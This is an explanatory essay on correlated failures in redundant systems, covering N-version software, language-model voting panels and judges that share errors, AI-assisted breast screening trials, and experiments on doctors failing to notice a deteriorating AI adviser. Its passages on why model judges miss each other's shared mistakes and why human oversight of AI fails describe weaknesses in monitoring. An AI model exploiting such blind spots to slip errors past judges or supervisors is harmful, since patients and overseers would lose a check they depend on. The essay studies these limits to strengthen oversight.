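The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so deliberate diversity could in theory do better than independence. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood reaches the same conclusion about redundant equipment in general.

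Suppose that half of the hard inputs in this example involve geometry and half involve rounding. Programs written with method A fail on 18% of the geometry inputs and 2% of the rounding inputs, and method B has the opposite pattern. Every program still fails on one input in 1,000 overall. Two programs written with method A both fail on about 16 inputs in 100,000, while one program from each method both fail on fewer than four. Mixing methods is therefore useful, but the joint failure rate is still 36 times what it would be if the programs failed independently. The methods would need almost perfectly complementary weaknesses to do better than independent failure.

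In practice, a manager rarely knows where a method's weaknesses lie. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, say they know of no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that a very different method may simply be worse, so that the mixed pair fails more often than two programs written with the better method. For systems in which three programs vote, they say one can construct cases where mixing methods reduces reliability.

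Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether software diversity is worth the trouble. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of the A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Boeing had a reasonable case, since the software-related aircraft incidents that Rushby examined stemmed from flawed requirements.

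### A hundred years without a coincident failure

Butler and Finelli explain why engineers can't avoid these models for very reliable systems by testing the versions together and counting how often they fail on the same input. Suppose each version has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour. If the versions failed independently, a vote of three would fail about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, more than 300 times as often.

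A test lasting 100 years covers about 877,000 hours and has a 92% chance of revealing no coincident failure. By the rule of three, that result would support an upper bound no lower than about 3.4 failures per million hours, but the engineers might well conclude that the versions are independent and claim the lower rate. They would have to test for about 3,400 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one coincident failure.

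Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore show that failures aren't independent in moderately reliable programs, whose coincident failures are common enough to observe, but they can't confirm independence at the reliability levels aviation requires.

### Language models that share mistakes

High cost used to limit N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest has revived now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Developers also use the models themselves as redundant components. They ask several models the same question and take the majority answer, or have one model, called a judge, check another's work.

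Language models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so their training is less separate than the education of the students in Virginia and California. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is a reason to mix developers. But it was also higher for more accurate models, so someone who picks the best model from each of several companies may get less diversity than they expect.

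When models make the same mistakes, voting can do worse than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but there is no way to tell which one from a vote. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the vote gives the weakest model as much weight as the best, and a user needs some questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

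Panels of judges have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave about 1,000 items to nine models and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

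For nine judges this gives 2.18. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, or about 2.6, so a thousand more judges of the same kind would add less than half a vote.

Even an average correlation can make a panel of models look safer than it is. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation figure could describe failures that vary from input to input. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, studied 67 models and measured how often all of them were wrong on the same question. Any method that has to select one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing which model to trust, fails on those questions. On open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated the rate of these joint failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, however, at least one model nearly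 always picked the right option. The same science questions showed either pattern depending on the answer format, so a multiple-choice benchmark may exaggerate a panel's knowledge.

### Judges from other developers

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is probably harmless. If an event is unpredictable, three sensible forecasters will give it similar odds and be wrong by a similar amount. But human forecasters face the same unpredictable events, so unpredictability can't fully explain the models' higher correlation.

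For a judge, the most relevant number is how often it accepts another model's mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 openly available models from five families to judge whether fixed claims were true. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p1 and p2, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then both accept it with probability

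p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)).

They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

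The formula shows why. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both models so that each accepts 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so developers would do better to measure particular pairs than to rely on a rule about mixing families. Gorbett and colleagues add that errors may be more correlated when a model judges another model's own writing, which is how developers normally use judges.

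They also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for the shared error rate, but the true rate can be much higher. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and the check can't distinguish them from correct answers.

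### What redundancy still buys

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of redundancy without eliminating it. In Knight and Leveson's data, a vote of three versions failed on average on 0.00004 of inputs, about 17 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, nearly 40 times lower. The NASA programs improved by a factor of 30. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so anyone using three particular versions still has to measure how they perform together.

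Redundancy is probably most useful for detecting trouble, if the wider system can respond safely when the components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much, because the crew could continue safely using backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

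When its programs disagree, an advisory system can pass the case to a person. In the two-class example, two programs would disagree on about 18 inputs in 10,000, which is few enough for careful review. Reviewing those disagreements would expose 90% of either program's failures, even though the two fail together a hundred times more often than they would if their failures were independent. Language models that are wrong 10% or 20% of the time would produce many more cases to review.

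Both programs fail on the remaining one input in 10,000, and the supervisor may never see these cases, because two programs that give the same wrong answer look like two that are right. The supervisor can learn about such failures only by also checking a random sample of the cases on which the programs agree. People can also fail on the same cases as a program, so a screening clinic has to measure whether a radiologist and a machine miss the same cancers.

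## Breast screening: a radiologist and a machine checking each other

Suppose a laboratory worker notices 80% of the hazards in an experiment and an AI assistant notices 70%. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calculates that together they miss 6%, because the assistant misses 30% of the 20% that the worker misses. If the worker is tired after a night shift and notices only half the hazards, adding the assistant reduces the misses from 50% to 15%.

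Radpour was responding to a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers judged current AI models unsafe for lab work because the models did not exceed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour argues that testers should instead measure how much safer people become when they work with the AI. This seems right, and engineers treat any redundant component this way. But the 6% figure assumes, as Radpour acknowledges, that the worker's errors are independent of the assistant's and that the worker acts on every correct alert.

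If the worker's and the assistant's errors are not independent, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20%. It is 0 if the assistant notices every hazard that the worker misses, and 20%, the same as for the worker alone, if it notices none of them. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives a joint miss rate of 11.5%. Even if the errors are independent, the joint miss rate is 13% when the worker dismisses half of the correct alerts.

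Even the upper limit of 20% assumes that the worker stays as careful as before. A worker who relies entirely on the assistant will miss 30% of hazards, which is worse than having no assistant.

Breast screening provides unusually good evidence about which of these outcomes happens in practice. For more than 20 years, researchers have studied people reading X-rays with computer assistance, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually reveal most of the cancers that were present at the time of screening.

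### A model of the reader and the machine

In breast screening, a reader, usually a radiologist, examines mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer. In Europe, two readers normally examine each mammogram.

Since 1998, clinics have been able to use computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious areas on the image. One early market leader, R2 ImageChecker, marked up to 90% of cancers in tests. In one study it also placed about two marks on the average case, so in ordinary screening nearly all of its marks would be false alarms. Readers were supposed to examine the mammogram unaided, then check any marked areas they had overlooked.

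If readers followed this procedure exactly, a cancer would go unnoticed only if both the reader and the tool overlooked it. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) began with a model based on this assumption but decided it was unsuitable. Readers might look at the marks too early, or judge a marked area differently from one they had found themselves. They also may not treat noticing and judging as separate steps.

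Their second model makes no assumption about how the marks influence the reader. It needs three probabilities for each class of cancer:

- m, the probability that the machine fails to mark the cancer
- a, the probability that the reader misses a cancer that the machine has marked
- b, the probability that the reader misses a cancer that the machine has not marked

A miss by the reader means a decision not to recall the woman, even if the reader noticed the cancer and judged it harmless. The probability of a miss is then

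(1 − m) × a + m × b = a + m × (b − a).

The difference b − a shows how closely the reader's success follows the machine's. Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented but realistic numbers.

| Class of cancer | Share of cancers in the field | m | a | b | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.143 |
| Difficult | 10% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.605 |

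Weighting the two classes by their frequency gives an overall miss rate of 0.189. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same reader and machine would have a miss rate of 0.235. The weights matter because a trial can rarely copy a clinic's operational profile. Trials usually include far more cancers than ordinary screening because they would otherwise take too long.

Suppose the machine's designers can make it ten times better at either easy or difficult cancers. According to the model, improving it on the difficult ones is the better choice, even though the easy ones are nine times as common.

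| Machine | Predicted miss rate in the field |
|---|---|
| Unimproved | 0.189 |
| Fails to mark a tenth as many easy cancers | 0.187 |
| Fails to mark a tenth as many difficult cancers | 0.171 |
| Marks every cancer | 0.166 |

The reader misses 14% of easy cancers when the machine marks them and 18% when it doesn't, so extra marks on easy cancers make little difference. For difficult cancers, the reader misses 40% with a mark and 90% without one. A designer who looked only at the machine's error rate would probably make the wrong choice.

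Averages can also mislead someone assessing the whole system. In this example, the machine fails to mark 10.4% of all cancers, and a missing mark raises the reader's miss rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Combining these averages gives a predicted overall miss rate of 17.5%. The true rate is 18.9% because the machine fails most often on the difficult cancers, where its marks help the reader most. As with the redundant programs, variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than the averages imply.

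The difference b − a does not prove that the marks help the reader. Suppose half of a class of cancers are obvious to both the reader and the machine, and the other half are invisible to both. The reader then succeeds exactly when the machine does, so b − a is 1, even if the reader never looks at the marks. To measure the marks' effect, researchers need to show readers the same cancers with and without the marks.

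### The floor under the miss rate

Even if the machine marked every cancer, the miss rate would still be 0.166, because readers sometimes dismiss cancers that the machine has marked. Reducing the rate further would require a change in the readers' behaviour. In the example, a perfect machine would prevent only about one miss in eight.

Improving the reader could achieve more. If training halved the reader's miss rate on easy cancers that the machine has marked, from 14% to 7%, the overall miss rate would fall to about 0.130 with no change to the machine.

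The floor also changes if readers respond to a better machine by paying less attention. Strigini and colleagues thought that readers might not notice an improvement, since cancers are rare and the machine rarely fails to mark one. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, with seven cancers per thousand, sees about 35 cancers, and the machine in the example would fail to mark three or four of them. The radiologist might learn of these failures months later, or never, so experience is also a poor guide to how far to trust an image with no marks.

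### Fifty readers with and without the tool

In a British trial by Taylor and colleagues, 50 readers each judged mammograms from 180 women twice, once with ImageChecker's marks and once without. Sixty of the women had cancer, and the screening programme had originally missed 20 of those cancers. The tool had no significant effect on sensitivity or false alarms, which could suggest that readers ignored the marks.

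Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether the tool's good and bad effects had cancelled out. Using readings made without the tool, they measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and a reader's discriminating ability as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. They then modelled how the tool's effect varied with both measures, and used the results to divide the readers and the cancers into two groups each.

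| Share of cancers detected | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, without the tool | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most discriminating readers, without the tool | 92% | 40% |
| The tool alone | 82% | 27% |

With the tool, the 44 less discriminating readers' sensitivity for the easier cancers rose by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). The six most discriminating readers' sensitivity for the difficult cancers fell by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257). They detected about 40% of these cancers unaided and about 26% with the tool.

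These changes amount to roughly 32 more correct decisions in one group and 13 fewer in the other, out of about 3,000 decisions on women with cancer. The lack of a clear average effect is therefore not surprising.

The table also shows that the tool marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers. It tended to make errors on the same cases as the readers it was meant to help. On average, it helped weaker readers with cancers that most readers already detected, but it failed to mark most of the cancers that only the best readers had much chance of finding.

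The drop of 0.145 is the less certain of the two results. It comes from about 90 decisions by six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. They chose the boundaries between the groups after seeing where the effects were largest, which tends to exaggerate them. Readers who do best in one session may also do worse in the next because their first result was partly luck. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the drop, because discriminating ability was only weakly related to sensitivity. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, since other experiments also found that readers did worse on cancers the tool failed to mark.

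### When the tool fails to mark a cancer

The British trial contained only about 16 cancers that the tool had failed to mark correctly. To study more of these failures, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The tool had marked ten of the cancers correctly. In 11 cases of cancer it had marked only the wrong areas, and in the other nine it had marked nothing.

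Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases using the tool's marks, without being warned that the tool would fail more often than before. They detected 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cancers were just hard to see, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the tool. This group detected 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the tool | Correct decisions without the tool |
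|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers where it marked only the wrong areas | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers it did not mark at all | 21% | 46% |
| All healthy women | 90% | 86% |

Six experienced readers then re-examined the cancers, and their comments suggested that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, sensitivity was 61% with the tool and 73% without it. For cancers with no marks at all, it was 33% with the tool and 54% without.

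Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Qualifications probably do not explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. But the group with the tool also recalled fewer healthy women, so its members may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That could account for part of the gap, though it does not easily explain why the gap was largest for cancers with no marks.

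Many readers apparently did not notice that the tool was performing badly. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones.

*Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, discusses several ways in which a missing mark could mislead a reader. The reader might search an unmarked image less carefully, or might notice something ambiguous and take the missing mark as reassurance that it is harmless. Readers who know they will see the marks later might also become less cautious in their first judgement, and could then miss more cancers even while following the instructions.

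It is reasonable to take reassurance from an unmarked image, because when a tool marks so many harmless features, the absence of marks is some evidence that the woman is healthy. The tool's frequent false alarms may therefore have contributed to misses by making unmarked images more reassuring, although Radpour treats false alarms as "operational friction" and misses as the real danger.

The chapter also describes an analysis of 5,839 reports from the British trial, in which readers had noted the features that made them suspicious. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, readers using it were less likely to detect the cancer or judge it malignant. In about 13.5% of the correct recalls, the reader had picked out something harmless and overlooked the cancer. This happened about as often with the tool as without it. A count of recalls therefore overstates how many cancers readers see, although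 further tests may still find the cancers they overlook.

Two other research groups found that readers did worse on unmarked cancers. One group, Taplin and colleagues, had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without a tool. With the tool, the radiologists detected more of the cancers it marked and fewer of the visible cancers it did not mark. Fenton and colleagues compared decisions with and without such tools for more than 200,000 women at 43 American screening centres. They found more recalls and biopsies with the tools but a negligible increase in cancers detected.

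### The Swedish trial

A much larger trial in southwest Sweden has since tested a newer AI system, used in a different way. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

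The AI sorted the examinations by giving each one a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

| Risk score | Radiologists who read the examination | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the software hid the marks until they chose to display them, which they were supposed to do at the end of their reading. For examinations in roughly the top 1% of risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could take a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together.

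The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. The researchers set out to show that this rate was no more than 20% higher with AI than without it, so the AI could miss some cancers and still meet the target. Even with this margin, they needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare.

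| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, the number of false alarms was almost the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists breast screening among the tasks with the strongest evidence that AI helps.

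About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity could come from detecting cancers that would otherwise have surfaced more than two years later or never caused harm. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers detected at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported screening detected 76 more cancers, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If none of the 76 extra cancers would have surfaced within two years, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78.4%, with no reduction in interval cancers.

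Early detection can still be valuable. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Detection of the lowest grade of pre-invasive cancer, which is the most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment, did not increase. The AI group also had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers, though the trial was not designed to test those differences. It will take longer to learn whether the women benefit.

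### What the radiologists and the design contributed

The radiologists prevented a large number of false alarms. The AI gave 7.2% of examinations the highest score, 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of all the women screened. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls. Even among about the top 1% of examinations, radiologists recalled only 38.9%.

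The older tools gave every reader the same kind of help, whereas the Swedish system also set how many radiologists read each examination, sending a second radiologist only the 7% where a cancer was most likely. It left most examinations unmarked, while the older tools' marks were so common that readers had good reason to find them distracting.

Hernström and colleagues also deliberately used the AI's scores to create a "beneficial bias" in radiologists. A high score would make them more alert to cancer, and a low score would make them less likely to recall healthy women. This is sensible if the scores are accurate. But if the AI gives a cancer a score of 3, the image carries no marks, and the only radiologist who reads it already expects it to be normal. Under the usual procedure, two radiologists would have read it without that expectation.

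Low scores may therefore have increased the chance that a reader misses a cancer when the machine does too, which is b in Strigini and colleagues' model. The trial's overall result suggests that other benefits outweighed any such effect. It does not show which parts of the design were responsible, because the same women received both the sorting and the marks. A clinic that adopted only one could not assume it would get the same result.

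The improvement seems to have extended to some difficult cases. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts, in which cancers are harder to see, was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Invasive lobular cancers, which can look very subtle on a mammogram, may be an exception. Screening detected 31 of them with AI and 40 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a smaller Spanish study of AI-supported reading also found relatively fewer of them.

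The system degraded gracefully when software failures left 342 examinations without an AI analysis, because these went to the standard reading by two radiologists. The clinics could handle the extra readings because only 0.6% of examinations needed them. If the AI stopped working altogether, the clinics would need about 79% more readings than they do with it, and a clinic that had reduced its staff to match the lower workload might not manage them.

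### Rare failures and later studies

A wrong low score is harder to catch than a missing score, because it looks the same as a correct low score. Suppose a hidden fault gave a low score to one examination in 1,000, whatever the image showed. It would have affected about 53 women in the Swedish trial. At the trial's cancer rate, there is about a two in three chance that none of them had cancer, in which case the fault would have caused no misses. In a programme screening a million women a year, the same fault would affect about eight women with cancer each year.

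The rule of three gives a more general limit. The group with AI had about 420 cancers, including those that appeared between screenings. If a particular kind of failure occurred in none of them, it could still affect up to 0.7% of cancers. This limit also assumes that someone would have recognised the failure. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of seven studies covering 447,676 mammography examinations, found that only one reported technical failures of the AI.

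The trial used one version of one company's AI, with X-ray machines from a single manufacturer. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading mammograms, and Swedish clinics recall few women by international standards. The results may not carry over to other equipment, less experienced readers or a later version of the software. They also cannot show how radiologists would respond if the AI gradually became less accurate. Testing that needs a different kind of experiment.

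Other trials use the AI in place of one of the two radiologists. In a Stockholm study reported by AuntMinnie, Dembrower and colleagues had the AI read mammograms independently. One radiologist plus the AI performed about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false alarms overall. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported the launch of a British trial in November. According to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026), it will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether AI can replace the second reader. At seven cancers per thousand women, it would include nearly 5,000 cancers, so it should reveal some problems that were too rare to appear in Sweden.

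Radiologists and AI reading the same mammogram will both miss cancers that do not show up on it, a common-cause failure that a larger trial cannot fix. A different type of scan offers more diversity than another reader of the same image. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial in which AI identified women at high risk of cancer despite a clear mammogram. Those who then had an MRI scan, which uses magnetic fields instead of X-rays, had a more than fivefold lower rate of what the trial calls "early detection failure". However, the extra scan protects only the women the AI selects, so a woman with a hidden cancer and a low risk rating would still get a clear result.

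## Doctors supervising an AI adviser that gets worse

The Swedish breast-screening trial used one version of its AI throughout. In ordinary use, an adviser can get worse after a hospital installs it, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in the patients it sees, and the doctor reading its answers may be the only person who can notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice. They gave 48 participants an adviser that became less accurate during the session, until every answer was wrong.

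### The heart-sound experiment

Participants listened through headphones to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each one as normal or abnormal (having a murmur or similar flow noise). A screen showed the patient's age group and sex, the position of the stethoscope, two pictures of the sound and the AI's verdict. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI was 96% accurate, a figure based on a published system, but they had edited the verdicts by hand to control how many were wrong.

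The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on nine in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the sound unaided first, and could change their answer after seeing the verdict. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing because it makes people form their own opinion before seeing the advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

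The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They caught some errors, since they were more accurate than the AI in the last three blocks. But the second group's unaided judgements did not get worse over the session, and in those three blocks they were more accurate than the final answers.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible tests of successful oversight. The doctor and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or at least do no worse than the doctor alone. The participants failed the first test in the first block, when they scored 81% against the AI's 90%, and failed the second test in the other three blocks.

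After the AI gave ten wrong answers in a row, only six of the 48 participants mentioned, without prompting, that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's verdict scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the verdict first. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, that gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The result is still disappointing for a popular remedy. The answers that the judge-first group initially wrote down were on average as good as before, but the participants then abandoned many of the correct ones.

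### What a doctor can learn from a disagreement

During the session, participants' confidence in their unaided judgements fell before their trust in the AI did, although the accuracy of those judgements did not fall. They seem to have blamed themselves for the growing number of disagreements with the AI.

This was more reasonable than it looks, because participants could see whether they agreed with the AI but not which of them was right. A hypothetical doctor might be right 80% of the time alone and make errors that are independent of the AI's.

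| AI's accuracy | AI's false alarms in ten | AI's misses in ten | Expected disagreements in ten | Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 4.4 | 73% |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 5 | 80% |
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 8 | 100% |

A doctor who believes the advertised 96% accuracy should expect the AI to be right in 86% of disagreements, and so should defer to it. Deferring is correct in the first block and increasingly wrong after it. The only visible sign that the AI has got worse is that disagreements become more common, which a doctor who finds heart sounds difficult can easily attribute to a run of hard cases.

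Someone with the correct answers would have spotted the problem from the second block alone, because an adviser that is 96% accurate has less than a one in 2,000 chance of making four or more errors in ten cases.

The experiment was limited to one narrow task, without a patient to examine. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, though adjusting for experience did not change the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the fall. The adviser's decline was also abrupt, and the last block changed two things at once. A real adviser is more likely to lose a few percentage points over several months, or to fail only on one group of patients, and either would probably be harder to notice than ten wrong answers in a row.

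### Automation bias, complacency and vigilance

Researchers first described automation bias, or accepting a system's output too readily, in aviation. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate in medicine comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI product suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

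Following advice can still help overall. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors used a language model to help classify deposits in the arteries of the neck. Their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21, but in 33 of 800 readings they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Complacency is a related problem, in which a supervisor checks a system less often because it has worked well so far. An overworked doctor who carefully reads only every tenth AI report may never see the one that is wrong. Automation bias can affect even a doctor who looks at every case, because the AI's answer influences how the doctor interprets the evidence.

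Attention also declines when there is little to find. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the jumps. A doctor checking a good AI for mistakes has much the same job.

As an adviser improves, its supervisor gets less practice at catching errors. A doctor who reviews 20 AI answers a day will encounter two errors a day if the AI is 90% accurate, one a week if it is 99% accurate, and one every ten weeks if it is 99.9% accurate. The doctor learns only from the errors that somebody discovers. Overruling the AI also becomes less likely to be correct. The hypothetical doctor who is right 80% of the time would be right in only 4% of disagreements with a 99% accurate adviser, and so would learn from experience to stop overruling it. If the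 AI does most of the diagnosing, the doctor's own skill may also fade, a risk that Schlicker and colleagues raise too.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give fluent explanations instead of the heart-sound AI's one-word verdicts, and doctors can choose when to ask for one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases.

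Physicians given error-free advice scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

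Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information, and the trial's design supports their argument. Every physician had advice from an AI, and none received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial cannot show that the errors were more persuasive because they came from a machine. It also had no group working without advice, so some of the 14 points must reflect how much good advice helped the other group rather than how much bad advice did harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* provides separate evidence of harm. It describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved unaided.

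Even if this reply is right, the main point about supervision holds. A supervisor's job is to catch wrong information, and physicians trained for that job often failed to. It matters little to the patient whether the cause was automation bias or trust in a plausible source. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* also found that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. It notes that designers can change how an AI system presents its advice, whereas nobody can regulate what doctors tell one another.

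Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried such a change in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and all of them received advice containing deliberate errors in three cases. Half also saw a "nudge" that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a guide to how far to trust it in general, and rated its advice on each case with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

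This is encouraging, but the confidence interval includes quite small benefits, and the trial cannot show how much each part of the nudge contributed. The researchers also planted the errors, and the three other models may be good at spotting planted errors but much worse at spotting those ChatGPT makes naturally, since language models often share mistakes. If the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green, and the physician might check less than with no light.

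### Whether removing the doctor would help

If supervisors miss so many errors and also overrule correct answers, a hospital might do better without them. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued this in the medical journal JAMA. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predicts that AI alone will soon outperform both doctors and doctors using AI at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. Once that happens, they write, a doctor assigned to correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

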